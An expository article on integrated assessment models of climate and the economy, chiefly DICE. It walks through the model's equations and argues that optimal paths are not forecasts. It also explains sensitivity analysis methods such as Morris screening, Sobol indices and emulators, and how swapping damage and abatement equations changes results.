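# Sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models to changes in objective functions and structural assumptions

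## What integrated assessment models are and what counts as their structure

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations that links an economy to a technological or natural system, such as energy or the climate, and projects both over decades or centuries. Most IAMs serve climate policy, according to *What are IAMs* by the IAM Consortium, an association of groups that build them. Researchers have made similar models of air pollution and water use, and GATE applies the same approach to the automation of work by AI.

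Governments rely on the results of these models. The United States has used DICE, the best known of them, to put a money value on the harm from carbon emissions, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, takes emission scenarios from larger models. Nobody can check a projection for 2100 against the outcome in time to use it, but analysts can change the model and see which results change. Some results reflect evidence about the world, while others reflect arbitrary choices in how the equations were written. Analysts should therefore test whether a long-run projection still holds when the model's structure changes. Following one run from start to finish is the easiest way to see what that structure is.

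### One run of DICE

William Nordhaus developed DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, around 1990. The equations below follow the 2023 version, as set out in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024). Some parameter values come from the 2023 working paper of the same title.

The model treats the world as one economy that makes one good, in steps of five years. A *social planner*, an imagined single decision maker for the whole economy, settles two things at each step: how much of output to invest instead of consuming, and what share of emissions to cut, which economists call *abatement*. The rest follows from the equations. Output comes first:

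Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω) · A · K^γ · L^(1−γ)

K is the capital stock, L the population (which is also the workforce), A productivity, and γ a constant, 0.3, that sets how strongly output responds to capital. The two brackets reduce output to account for Ω, the share that warming destroys, and Λ, the share spent on abatement.

Production causes emissions of carbon dioxide:

E = (σY + N)(1 − μ)

Here Y is output before the two deductions, σ the emissions per unit of output when nobody tries to cut them, N the emissions from land use, and μ the share that the planner cuts. The gas accumulates in the air and traps heat:

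F = 3.93 · log₂(M/M₀) + G

M is the carbon now in the atmosphere, M₀ the amount in 1765, G the effect of other gases, and F the total extra heating in watts per square metre. Each doubling of M adds the same 3.93 watts. Temperature follows with a lag, because the oceans warm slowly, and one doubling eventually brings 3.0 °C of warming. That warming, T, feeds back on the economy through the *damage function*, and abatement has a cost function of its own:

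Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T²

Λ = θ₁ · μ^θ₂

With ψ₁ at 0 and ψ₂ at 0.003467, warming of 3 degrees reduces output by 3.1% and warming of 4.5 degrees reduces it by 7.0%. θ₁ is the cost of ending all emissions, which falls from 11% of output in 2020 to 2.7% by 2100. The exponent θ₂ is 2.6, so the first cuts are the cheapest, and halving emissions costs about a sixth as much as ending them.

The planner divides what is left, Q, between consumption and investment. Investment builds the next period's capital, and the loop starts again. Across all periods the planner wants the largest possible value of

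W = Σ L · [c^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] · Π

where c is consumption per person, φ sets how quickly an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer, and Π is a discount factor. *Discounting* means counting a later benefit for less than the same benefit now, so Π shrinks with time. W is the *objective function*. A unit of output can feed somebody today. It can become a machine that yields more output later, and more emissions with it. Or it can pay for abatement and spare later generations some damage. On the best path no small shift between these uses would raise W.

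The planner also has *perfect foresight*. *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change*, which uses an earlier version of DICE, explains that decisions on saving and emission cuts rest on full knowledge of future abatement prices and damage, and calls this "clearly a simplification".

Three runs from Barrage and Nordhaus illustrate the model's outputs. The first continues present policies, with a carbon price that starts at about $6 a tonne and grows by 2.5% a year. The second maximises W. The third also maximises W but limits warming to 2 °C.

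| | Current policy | Cost-benefit optimum | Optimum with 2 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions cut in 2050 | 10% | 39% | 55% |
| Emissions cut in 2100 | 22% | 84% | 99% |
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6 °C | 2.6 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Damage in 2100, share of output | 4.4% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Present value of consumption, trillions of 2019 dollars | 6,540 | 6,659 | 6,647 |
| Social cost of carbon in 2020, 2019 dollars per tonne of CO₂ | 66 | 50 | 75 |

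The *social cost of carbon* (SCC) in the last row is the discounted monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

The world acts quite differently in the second and third runs, but the present value of welfare differs by only $12 trillion out of about $6,650 trillion, or about 0.2%. When such different policies yield nearly the same welfare, the optimum is a weak guide to how much to cut emissions by 2050.

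The cost equation implies that the optimal policy's 84% emissions cut in 2100 takes about 1.7% of that year's output. Damage takes another 2.3%. The total, 4.0%, is only slightly below the 4.4% that damage alone takes under current policy, and the comparison must be less favourable earlier in the century, since the cuts come before the warming they prevent. Yet the optimal policy is worth $120 trillion, or 1.8% of all discounted consumption, so on this arithmetic most of the gain comes after 2100. By then the current-policy path is heading past 4 °C, and Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage function is not well suited to temperatures above that. The headline benefit of climate policy in DICE therefore depends on the part of the damage function with the least evidence.

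### Models with a fixed target, and models with no objective

DICE is a *cost-benefit IAM*: it weighs the cost of abatement against the damage avoided. The larger models behind most IPCC scenarios are *process-based IAMs*, with explicit power plants, vehicles, fuels and land uses. IMAGE, MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, REMIND and WITCH are well-known examples. Guivarch, Kriegler and colleagues (2022), in *Annex III*, the methods annex to an IPCC report, explain that modellers mostly use them for cost-effectiveness analysis. Somebody fixes a climate target in advance, and the model finds the cheapest way to reach it. In schematic form, for a model of the energy system:

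minimise Σ D(t) · pᵢ(t) · xᵢ(t), subject to Σ E(t) ≤ B

Here xᵢ(t) is how much of technology i the energy system builds or runs in period t, pᵢ(t) is its unit cost, and D(t) is a discount factor. The first sum runs over technologies and periods. B is a carbon budget, the total the world may still emit. Further constraints require supply to cover demand and limit how fast each technology can grow.

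This problem omits damage from warming, as do all but a few process-based models. The budget B makes the model cut emissions, as Ω does in DICE. Such a model can therefore be used to project how much wind power would be built in a 2 °C world, but not to judge whether 2 °C is the right target. DICE includes damage but, as PARIS REINFORCE's *The Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy (DICE)* points out, has a single cost function in place of the many mitigation options in large models such as GCAM or TIAM.

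The two classes are less separate than this suggests. DICE can also be run with a target, as in the third run above, and *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* uses a modified DICE in this way. Results from process-based models also feed into DICE. Barrage and Nordhaus took the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions, $515 in 2050, from the median of a set of process-based runs. If DICE and a process-based model both show that deep cuts are expensive, the two results therefore rest partly on the same evidence.

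Some IAMs have no objective function. A *simulation model* applies rules of behaviour to the present state of the system to compute the next one. In the macro-econometric models that Guivarch and colleagues describe, the rules are statistical estimates from past data, demand drives supply, and prices adjust with a delay. Even FUND, a small cost-benefit model like DICE, is classed as a simulation model in notes from the University of Victoria. *Recursive-dynamic* models fall between simulation and full optimisation. Their decision makers solve each period in turn without foreseeing the later ones. The resulting path is very unlikely to be the best one over the whole century, but it may be closer to how governments and firms behave.

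### Four things an analyst can change

*Comparing energy system optimization models and integrated assessment models* (Henke, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes structural from parametric differences between models. Structural differences are in how the models represent the world, while parametric differences are in which state of the world their input numbers describe. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) uses finer categories, four of which matter here.

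*Parameters* are numbers inside a fixed equation. One example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. The IPCC's best estimate is 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C.

*Scenario inputs* are whole paths, such as those of population, productivity and the carbon intensity σ, that the modeller brings in from outside the model. Climate researchers commonly take them from the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, standard storylines that range from a sustainable world to one that runs on fossil fuels.

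*Structural assumptions* concern the form of the model, such as its equations, its actors and its constraints. The 2023 revision of DICE contains a clean example. In older versions the carbon cycle was linear, so that the same fraction of any release of carbon stayed in the air after a century, whatever its size. Detailed models disagree. They leave 30% of a 100-billion-tonne pulse in the air after 100 years, but 70% of a 5,000-billion-tonne pulse, because oceans and land absorb less as they fill up. No choice of parameters lets a linear model produce both figures, so Barrage and Nordhaus replaced the equations. (The new ones still track the very large pulse poorly.)

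The last kind is *value judgements*, which look just like parameters in the code. DICE-2016 multiplied welfare by 0.985 for each year of delay, while the economist Nicholas Stern argued on ethical grounds for 0.999. More measurement will narrow the range for climate sensitivity, but it will not settle how much a person born in 2090 should count. Barrage and Nordhaus partly avoid the dispute by choosing values that fit market rates of return, though using market behaviour as the standard is itself a judgement. Their SCC for 2020 rises from $32 at a constant discount rate of 5% to $485 at 1%. The Ramsey formula links such rates to φ and to the weight on future welfare.

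The boundary between parameters and structure is less sharp than this list suggests, because it depends partly on how the equation is written. In the damage function Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T², changing ψ₁ from zero to another value adds a linear term to a purely quadratic curve, but the modeller only has to edit a number in the code. If the function had been written as Ω = ψT², the same change would have required a new term, and most people would call it structural. Similarly, the exponent is part of the structure if it is fixed at 2, but becomes a parameter if the term is written as T^b. Even the economist Martin Weitzman's proposal, a steep extra term that makes 6 °C of warming destroy half of output, could be included in the equation from the start with a coefficient of zero.

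Other changes cannot be made this way. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that their function leaves out effects that depend on the speed of warming, and captures the effects of prolonged warming only indirectly at best. No setting of ψ₁, ψ₂ or b will add a penalty for speed, because the temperature at one date does not determine how fast it was reached. A workable rule is to count as structure whatever stays the same however the model's numbers are set. What counts as structure then depends on how the model is written, and for DICE even that is a little unclear, because *Feedback, Dynamics, and Optimal Control in Climate Economics* (2018) points out that there is no definitive statement of the model, only a manual and the code. Varying every number in the file tests only the choices that the modeller wrote as numbers.

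### An optimal path is not a forecast

An optimal path describes what a planner with a given goal should do. Readers understandably confuse it with a forecast, which describes what people will do.

Barrage and Nordhaus's working paper interprets optimisation either as a simulation of a system of competitive markets or as a way to compare policies by their effect on welfare. The first interpretation relies on a standard result in economics that, if households and firms are well informed and prices cover all costs, competition leads to an outcome that a planner could have chosen. Modellers can then predict the market outcome by solving the planner's problem. This may be tolerable for saving and investment, but it fails for abatement because the people who burn coal do not pay for the damage, which is the reason to have a climate policy.

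Barrage and Nordhaus intend their current-policy run as a description and their optimal run as an "efficiency benchmark". They call the assumptions behind the optimum highly optimistic, since every country participates from 2025 under one harmonised carbon price. But both runs come from the same solver and are plotted by year on the same chart. The current-policy run also depends on the objective function, because the planner still maximises W with climate policy held fixed. A different W can therefore change the forecast as well as the recommended policy.

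This mistake is even easier to make with process-based models. Their results are conditional statements, such as "if the world keeps to budget B at the lowest cost, it builds this much solar power by 2050." Without the first half, the sentence becomes a prediction. *Scenarios* (2022) describes how these models' scenarios became central to the IPCC's assessments, and that standing encourages people to read the results as predictions. Guivarch and colleagues note that real decisions are not always optimal and that policymakers may struggle to carry out a plan that assumes perfect knowledge of the future.

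A result that stays much the same across a stated set of changes to the model is *robust*. Robust results are the natural candidates for belief, but runs can also agree because they all hit the same constraint in the model. In the preliminary results of the 2023 working paper, seven runs cut emissions in 2030 by exactly 24%. They include the cost-benefit optimum, the 2 °C run, a run with damage about three times as high, and runs with discount rates from 1% to 4%. They agree because DICE lets the share of emissions cut rise by at most 12 percentage points per five-year step, which limits the cut to 24% after two steps. Three of the seven runs are still at the limit in 2040, with a cut of exactly 48%. With a 5% discount rate, the planner stays below the limit and cuts emissions by 19% in 2030.

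## How to measure which assumptions drive a result

*Sensitivity analysis* systematically searches for the assumptions a result depends on, such as the limit behind the identical 2030 cuts in DICE. The analyst changes a model's inputs, runs it again, and works out how much of the spread in the results comes from each change. Statisticians designed most of these methods for numerical parameters, but the methods also work for structural assumptions if the analyst codes each choice as a switch. For example, the model could use a quadratic damage function when the switch is 0 and a steeper one when it is 1.

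### Output, policy and ranges

The analyst starts by choosing a model result to study, since an input can dominate one result and hardly affect another. Arandjelović, Shevchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Solving stochastic climate-economy models*, added random shocks to DICE. Uncertainty about productivity accounted for almost all the variance of world economic output in 2100, but only about 2% of the variance of temperature.

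The analyst must also decide whether to hold policy fixed or optimise it again when an input changes. Butler, Reed and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models*, took policies that DICE had already optimised, held them fixed and varied the rest of the model. This shows how a given plan performs if the world differs from the modeller's best guess. A common alternative is to solve the model again for every set of inputs, which shows how the recommended policy changes. But this assumes the planner knows each new value in advance. Arandjelović and colleagues consider that unrealistic, and their planner knows only the probabilities. Two studies of DICE can rank the same inputs differently because they treat policy differently.

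The next step is to list the inputs, with a range for each number and the settings of each switch. A modest range for a growth rate can produce an absurd population after a century, so it helps to plot the paths produced by the ends of each range. Reed's talk *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model*, about the same project as Butler's paper, shows such plots for population, productivity and carbon intensity. Two versions of an equation should also agree at some reference point, such as the damage at 2 °C of warming. Otherwise, switching between them will change the height of the curve as well as its shape.

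### Which runs to make

Suppose a model has two structural switches, A and B. Its output is 10 with both off, 20 with only A on, 12 with only B on, and 42 with both on.

*One-at-a-time* testing starts from a reference case, changes one input, records the result and puts the input back. If both switches are off in the reference case, turning on A alone raises the result by 10, and turning on B alone raises it by 2. Adding these effects to the starting value of 10 gives 22, but the actual result with both switches on is 42. The method misses the *interaction*, the part of the effect that appears only when both inputs change. The measured effects also depend on the reference case. If both switches are on at the start, turning off A alone lowers the result by 30, and turning off B alone lowers it by 22. A therefore looks five times as important as B in the first case, but only about 1.4 times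 as important in the second.

A *full factorial design* runs every combination. It misses nothing, but k two-way switches require 2^k runs.

*Morris screening* repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points. At each one the analyst moves every input once, in random order, and computes its elementary effect:

EEᵢ = [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_k) − f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, x_k)] / Δ

Here f is the model and Δ is the step size. The average absolute effect ranks the inputs, and a wide spread in an input's effects suggests interactions or curvature. In the example, A has effects of 10 and 30, and B has effects of 2 and 22. The spread shows that something else alters A's effect, although in a larger model it would not show what. Morris screening is useful for discarding inputs that hardly matter before a fuller analysis. Herman, Kollat and colleagues (2013) argued for the method in *Method of Morris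 effectively reduces the computational demands of global sensitivity analysis*, using river basin models.

*Sobol's method*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divides the variance of the output among the inputs and their combinations. If the inputs are independent of one another, the parts add up exactly:

Var(Y) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₖ

Vᵢ is the part due to input i alone, Vᵢⱼ the part due to the interaction of i and j, and so on up to the interaction of all k inputs. Dividing each part by the total variance gives the Sobol indices. Analysts mostly report two per input, the first-order index S and the total index T:

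Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

E means an average, and X₋ᵢ means all inputs except i. Sᵢ is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if we knew the true value of input i. Tᵢ is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew the true values of all the other inputs. Tᵢ includes every interaction involving input i, so a large gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ means that the input affects the result mainly in combination with others.

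In the example, with all four cases equally likely, the mean output is 21. The cases differ from it by −11, −1, −9 and 21, and the variance is the average of their squares, 161. The output averages 31 with A on and 11 with A off. Both are 10 away from the mean, so A alone contributes 100, or 62% of the variance. The averages for B are 27 and 15, both 6 away from the mean, so B alone contributes 36, or 22%. The remaining 25, or 16%, comes from the interaction between A and B. The total indices are 78% for A and 38% for B, and they add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

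Full factorial designs soon become impossible as inputs are added (see the run counts below). The counts are based on 20 starting points for Morris and a base sample of 1,000 for Sobol. An efficient Sobol design needs N(k + 2) runs, where N is the base sample size and k is the number of inputs.

| Method | Runs, 10 two-way switches | Runs, 31 inputs at two values each | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
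| One at a time | 11 | 32 | missed |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | 2.1 billion | all measured |
| Morris | 220 | 640 | detected, but not traced to pairs |
| Sobol sampling | 12,000 | 33,000 | total for each input |

With ten switches, the full factorial design needs fewer model runs than the Sobol sample, and the analyst can compute the Sobol indices from it without sampling error. It is usually the better design for testing a few structural choices. Sampling is preferable when there are many inputs, or when they can take any value in a range.

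Indices computed from a sample are estimates, so the last step is to check that they have converged. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) used a base sample of 100,000 for a simple IAM, which would take too much computing time for most larger models. A common check is the *bootstrap*, in which the analyst draws new samples from the finished runs, with replacement, and recomputes the indices each time. If the resulting intervals for two inputs overlap widely, the analyst cannot yet tell which input matters more.

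### Interactions in DICE

Butler and colleagues applied Sobol's method to the 2007 version of DICE. They rebuilt the model as a simulation that reproduces the original for any given policy, and varied the inputs under three policies that trade off climate damage against abatement costs differently. Interactions between inputs were large, changed over time and differed between policies.

Reed's talk gives figures from over 8 million runs that varied 31 inputs. The output is the present value of all costs (climate damage plus abatement). Each cell gives the first-order index and then the total index, with a dash where the talk does not list the figure.

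| Input | Business as usual | CO₂ held below double | Warming held to 2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the damage function | 11%, 59% | 10%, 34% | – |
| Climate sensitivity | 8%, 46% | 13%, 38% | 9%, 18% |
| Savings rate | 6%, 38% | 21%, 44% | 34%, 48% |
| Initial price of the backstop technology | – | – | 9%, 14% |
| Participation in abatement | – | – | 3%, 7% |

Under business as usual, the damage exponent explains 11% of the variance alone and 59% with its interactions. It matters most when warming is high and the economy is large. Strict climate policy limits warming, so the exponent matters less, while the number of participating countries and the price of the *backstop technology*, one that could replace all fossil fuels at a known price, matter more. The savings rate appears in the table partly because the design fixes policy, which makes the savings rate an input. In ordinary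 DICE, the planner chooses it.

According to Reed, damage depends on the same inputs throughout two centuries, but the interactions among those inputs grow over time. For abatement costs, both the important inputs and their interactions change from one period to another.

A run with every input at its best guess can therefore be far from the middle of the results. Under the policy that keeps carbon dioxide below double its pre-industrial level, the best-guess run has costs of 3.6% of consumption after 100 years. The median of Reed's sample is 6.8%, and only 14% of the runs cost less than the best-guess run. In a companion paper by the same team, *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* (2014), more than 90% of the sampled cases cost more than the reference case's $1.2 trillion, and the worst cost over $60 trillion. The 14% and 90% are shares of sampled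 cases and would change with the input ranges. Butler and colleagues explicitly decline to attach likelihoods to their combinations of inputs.

Butler and colleagues mainly criticised the use of expert judgement to shorten the list of inputs. In 2008 Nordhaus had picked eight inputs as the major ones and varied them one at a time. The eight did not include the damage exponent, the savings rate or participation. Butler and colleagues first reproduced his ranking for temperature, but when they varied a longer list of inputs jointly, they found sensitivities and interactions that the expert selection had misclassified. They also criticised DICE itself, finding that damage in the model responds too little to the inputs that describe the climate and the carbon cycle.

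### Measures from existing runs

Modellers often already have thousands of runs from a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws all inputs at random and runs the model for each draw. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) showed in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling* that such runs are enough to compute sensitivity measures, without a special sampling design. To estimate a first-order index, the analyst sorts the runs by one input, divides them into groups and averages the output in each group. If the averages differ a lot, the input matters. The same runs can be used for every input, so analysing more inputs does not require more runs.

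Variance is a poor summary of lopsided results, so Anderson and colleagues also used a measure called δ:

δᵢ = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y | Xᵢ)| dy ]

Here f(y) is the distribution of the output over all runs, and f(y | Xᵢ) is its distribution once input i is known. The measure is half the average area between the two curves. It is zero only if the output is independent of the input, and it does not change if the analyst converts the output to logarithms.

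They first used Nordhaus's eight inputs and his distributions. The original one-at-a-time ranking depends on the size of the step. Raising climate sensitivity by one standard deviation increases the SCC from $28.1 to $38.1 per tonne of carbon, while the same step in productivity growth increases it to $36.1. At two standard deviations productivity growth has the larger effect, and at three climate sensitivity does again. Changing only the price of the backstop technology, even by six standard deviations, moves the SCC by just a cent. But when all eight inputs varied together, the strongest interaction for the SCC was between this price and productivity growth, as in the two-switch example.

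Anderson and colleagues then varied all 51 inputs of DICE in 10,000 runs. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked as the most influential for any of the five outputs they studied. The capital exponent γ ranked first for the social cost of carbon, the damage exponent ranked first for both emissions in 2105 and the carbon tax, and initial productivity ranked first for temperature. The limit on fossil fuel extraction, one of Nordhaus's eight, ranked between 26th and 42nd for these four outputs.

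The comparison is weaker evidence against Nordhaus than it appears. Anderson and colleagues lacked distributions for most of the inputs, so they varied each one uniformly within 10% of its standard value. Climate sensitivity therefore ranged only from 2.7 to 3.3 °C, much narrower than the IPCC's likely range. Initial productivity also varied by 10%, although economists can estimate it from current data. The ranking therefore measures how strongly DICE responds to equal proportional changes in its inputs, and gives little information about which real uncertainties matter. Repeating the exercise with 5% and 20% gave consistent results, but that check still treats all inputs alike.

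The percentage rule also misses structural assumptions whose standard value is zero. The linear term of the damage function is one of these. It ranked joint last for every output because a 10% change left it at zero.

### Probabilities for inputs, and for structures

Every index depends on the ranges and probabilities that the analyst gives to the inputs. In the two-switch example, if A is on with a probability of 90% instead of 50% and nothing else changes, the variance falls to 145, of which A now explains 25% and B 69%. The ranking reverses, even though the model is the same, because A is nearly always on and so varies little, and B has its large effect when A is on.

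Researchers often disagree about the right distribution for a real input. Borgonovo, Morris and Plischke (2017), in *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions*, report that researchers gave climate sensitivity alone nineteen different distributions within ten years. Functional ANOVA is the general name for methods, such as Sobol's, that split a function into the effects of single inputs and of their combinations. Borgonovo and colleagues propose computing the indices separately under each plausible distribution. An input is robustly the most important if its lowest first-order index exceeds every other input's highest.

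They tried this on DICE without climate policy, using Nordhaus's eight inputs, with the change in temperature by 2100 as the output. Starting from Nordhaus's distributions, they reduced standard deviations by 50% or raised them by 20%, for one input at a time and then for all together, which made 19 cases including the original distributions. Climate sensitivity robustly ranked as the most important input. The price of the backstop technology came second in 16 cases, third in two and fourth in one, and the order of the three least important inputs never changed. The first-order indices added up to between 92% and 96%, so interactions were small. That does not contradict Butler and colleagues, who studied costs over longer lists of inputs. The test varied only the widths of the distributions, not their centres or the equations of DICE.

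The alternative is to give each candidate distribution a probability of its own and average the results. The same step can be taken with model structures. If m denotes the structure, the variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | m)] + Var(E[Y | m])

The total variance of a model result is the average variance within structures plus the variance of the mean results across structures. Dividing the variance across structures by the total gives the first-order index of the structural switch, the input that selects which structure the model uses. Computing this index requires a weight for each structure.

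The weight given to an equation can be read as a degree of belief that it is the better approximation for the purpose at hand. Many people object that no such probability exists. Climate sensitivity has a true value, which evidence can narrow down, but a quadratic damage function and a steeper one are both simplifications, so the probability that either is exactly true is zero. There are also no repeated trials from which to estimate a frequency, and nobody can list all the alternatives. Equal weights do not solve the problem, because they depend on which equations the analyst includes. If an analyst compares one quadratic function with one steep function, each gets a half, but adding a slightly altered copy of the quadratic gives the quadratic family a total of two thirds.

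The objection is right about the percentages. The figure of 62% for the variance explained by structure describes the analyst's runs and their weights rather than the world itself. But much of the analysis does not depend on the weights, including the four outputs (10, 20, 12 and 42) and the finding that A and B reinforce each other. The analyst can also check how far the weights would have to move to change the conclusion. With B at 50%, A remains the larger influence for any probability of A between 1% and 75%, so people whose estimates differ within that range can still agree on the ranking.

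### Models that are slow to run

Borgonovo and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a personal computer for 10,000 runs of DICE, so 19 separate samples would have taken over nine days. They instead ran one sample and fitted an *emulator* to it, a statistical approximation fast enough to replace the model in the remaining calculations. Their emulator used *Kriging*, which predicts the output at a new point from the runs near it. Another type, *polynomial chaos*, writes the output as a sum of polynomials whose contributions to the variance add up. The Sobol indices can then be calculated from the coefficients with almost no extra computation, as *Uncertainty quantification of coal seam gas production prediction using Polynomial Chaos* (2017) explains. *Tree-based ensemble methods for sensitivity analysis of environmental models* (Jaxa-Rozen and Kwakkel, 2018) compares another option, groups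 of decision trees, with the Sobol and Morris methods.

An emulator adds its own errors. The one for DICE reproduced 97% of the variance, which is easily enough to rank climate sensitivity first but less adequate for measuring interactions that amount to only 4% to 8%. An emulator is also unreliable outside the range of the model runs used to fit it, so Borgonovo and colleagues suggest fitting it to the widest distribution under consideration.

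Neural networks can now handle harder versions of the problem. Arandjelović and colleagues used them to solve a stochastic version of DICE, in which the planner must find the best response to every state the world might reach. Training the networks to approximate the value of each state took about 18 hours on a 64-core machine. An earlier study of a somewhat smaller problem had used 110,688 cores for up to eight hours. Having solved the model once, they simulated large numbers of futures with little further computation. The damage coefficient explained 55% of the variance in the 2020 SCC, and climate sensitivity explained 37%. For emissions, the sum of the first-order indices fell from above 95% in 2020 to just under 40% in 2150. Interactions thus became more important with time, as they did in Butler's study, which used fixed policies. One-at-a-time tests miss these interactions, so they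 are least reliable for the distant years that long-run models are most often used to study.

Other recent work analyzes outputs that are whole paths rather than single numbers. *Global Sensitivity and Domain-Selective Testing for Functional-Valued Responses* (2020) computed indices for paths of carbon dioxide emissions and found changes over time that a single index would hide. Chiani, Borgonovo and Tavoni (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis of integrated assessment models with multivariate outputs*, used *optimal transport*, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. An input is important if knowing its value greatly changes the distribution of the outputs. The method also allows for correlated inputs. The software package *gsaot* (2025) computes such measures from finished runs, and *Neural Conditional Transport Maps* (2025) trained a single neural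 network to compute them from 10,000 existing runs.

Chiani and colleagues applied their measure to RICE50+, a multi-region model related to DICE. In runs that balanced costs against benefits, emissions depended mainly on the carbon intensity of the economy and the cost of abatement. In runs that had to keep warming below 2 °C, climate sensitivity mattered most, because it determines how much the world may still emit. An emulator, a fast substitute for the full model, could not have revealed this change if it had been fitted only to the cost-benefit runs. The same applies to any switch between equations, so the analyst has to run the full model under each setting before an emulator is useful.

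## Changing the equations for climate damage and abatement cost

Structural tests are hard to interpret because a new equation can change the overall level of damage or cost as well as the shape of the curve. Suppose an analyst replaces the quadratic damage function in DICE with one that jumps at a threshold, and the social cost of carbon (SCC) doubles. The SCC may have doubled only because the new function produces more damage overall, in which case a larger coefficient in the quadratic function would have had the same effect.

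### A fair comparison between two equations

Perrissin Fabert, Espagne and colleagues (2013), in *The comparative impact of Integrated Assessment Models’ structures on optimal mitigation policies*, object that most earlier researchers compared a model's results with and without an added feature but did not translate the parameters between the two versions. Perrissin Fabert and colleagues translate them first. A structure S turns a list of parameter values x into results, but a second structure S′ needs a different list, so the analyst needs a rule E to convert x before comparing S(x) with S′(E(x)).

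Growth rates and climate sensitivity mean the same thing in both structures, so they carry over unchanged. For the damage parameters, the team uses an *equivalence criterion*, under which two structures are equivalent if they produce the same total undiscounted damage up to 2100 in a world without abatement. The team uses a path without abatement because an optimal path would already include the planner's response to each equation. The team leaves damage undiscounted because the structures differ mainly in when the damage occurs, and the comparison should reveal that difference.

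The team applied the criterion to RESPONSE, a small cost-benefit IAM in the tradition of DICE, with features that the analyst can switch on and off. It offers two damage functions:

Ω = κT²

Ω = κT + d / (1 + e^((T* − T)/w))

The second is a *sigmoid*, or S-shaped, curve. Damage rises linearly with slope κ, which has a different value in each function, and jumps by d around a threshold temperature T*. The parameter w sets how gradual the jump is. To satisfy the criterion, the team fixed κ, d and w and moved the threshold until the totals matched.

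In a hypothetical example of this procedure, warming rises steadily from 1 °C in 2020 to 4 °C in 2100 and output stays constant. The quadratic function from DICE then gives average damage of 2.4% of output over the 80 years. A sigmoid with a slope of 0.3% per degree and a sharp jump of 5% gives the same average if its threshold is 3 °C, which warming reaches in 2073.

The table compares these two curves with a third. *Sensitivity analysis of an integrated climate-economic model* (Bolker, Grasselli and Holmes, 2021) adds a term in the seventh power of temperature to a quadratic function, which brings its curve close to Weitzman's proposal.

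| Warming | Quadratic (DICE) | Sigmoid (invented example) | With seventh power (Bolker and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 °C | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 3.1% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| 4 °C | 5.5% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| 6 °C | 12.5% | 6.8% | 57% |

At 1 °C the three curves are about a tenth of a percentage point apart, so it would be hard to distinguish them using a century of past data. At 6 °C the highest is more than eight times the lowest.

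### Sixteen versions of one model

Abatement costs in RESPONSE also come in two forms. The full equation is

Λ = [ζμ + (B − ζ)μ^ν/ν + ξ²(μ − μ₋₁)²] / (1 + h)^t

Here μ is the share of emissions cut, μ₋₁ the share in the previous period, ζ the cost of the first unit, B the price of the backstop technology, ν an exponent and h the yearly rate at which technology gets cheaper. The last term in the square brackets represents *inertia*, the extra cost of changing quickly. Because the term is squared, raising the cut by 40 percentage points in one period incurs four times the penalty of raising it in four steps of 10 points, ignoring any fall in costs over time. Setting ξ to zero removes inertia. DICE represents the same idea more crudely, with a limit on how fast cuts can increase.

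The other switches concern uncertainty. The planner may know everything, or may be unsure about either climate sensitivity or the damage function until learning the truth in 2050 or 2150. The team ran 16 combinations of these features, each with the same 256 sets of parameters, which it calls worldviews. The worldviews combine four values each for economic growth (1% to 3% a year), the planner's impatience (0.1% to 3% a year), the fall in abatement costs, and climate sensitivity (2 to 4 °C). Each combination of features therefore gives a distribution of results across worldviews.

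With a quadratic damage function, uncertainty about the coefficient κ or climate sensitivity hardly changed the SCC or the path of abatement. Switching to a sigmoid function nearly halved the median SCC and reduced the median emissions cut in 2050 from nearly 30% to zero. By 2100, the cuts under the two functions were similar again.

Perrissin Fabert and colleagues attribute the delay to timing. Sigmoid damage comes late and abruptly, so discounting reduces it more, and the best policy is to wait and then cut emissions quickly. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 3%, the sigmoid's damage up to 2100 is worth about a fifth less than the quadratic's, although the undiscounted totals are equal. The slope of the curve probably contributes too, since the SCC measures the harm from one more tonne. At 2 °C, damage rises by 1.4% of output per degree of warming under the quadratic, but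 by only 0.3% under the sigmoid until the threshold is near.

Adding uncertainty to the sigmoid restored much of the early abatement. When the planner did not know where the threshold was, the typical cut in 2050 rose from zero to about 20%, and the SCC also rose. The longer the planner had to wait to learn the threshold, the higher and more scattered the results became. The team calls this effect precaution and found it only with the sigmoid.

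The reason is that uncertainty about κ leaves the quadratic curve of expected damage unchanged, while an uncertain threshold changes its shape. If κ may be high or low, expected damage at any temperature is the average κ times T², and the criterion keeps that average fixed. The planner therefore faces almost the same problem as before, so the finding that uncertainty does not matter follows partly from the test's design. Now suppose the threshold is uncertain, so that the jump in the invented example comes at either 2 °C or 4 °C, with equal probability, instead of at 3 °C. The expected total up to 2100 is the same, but the planner faces an even chance of losing 5% of output from 2047 instead of a certain loss from 2073.

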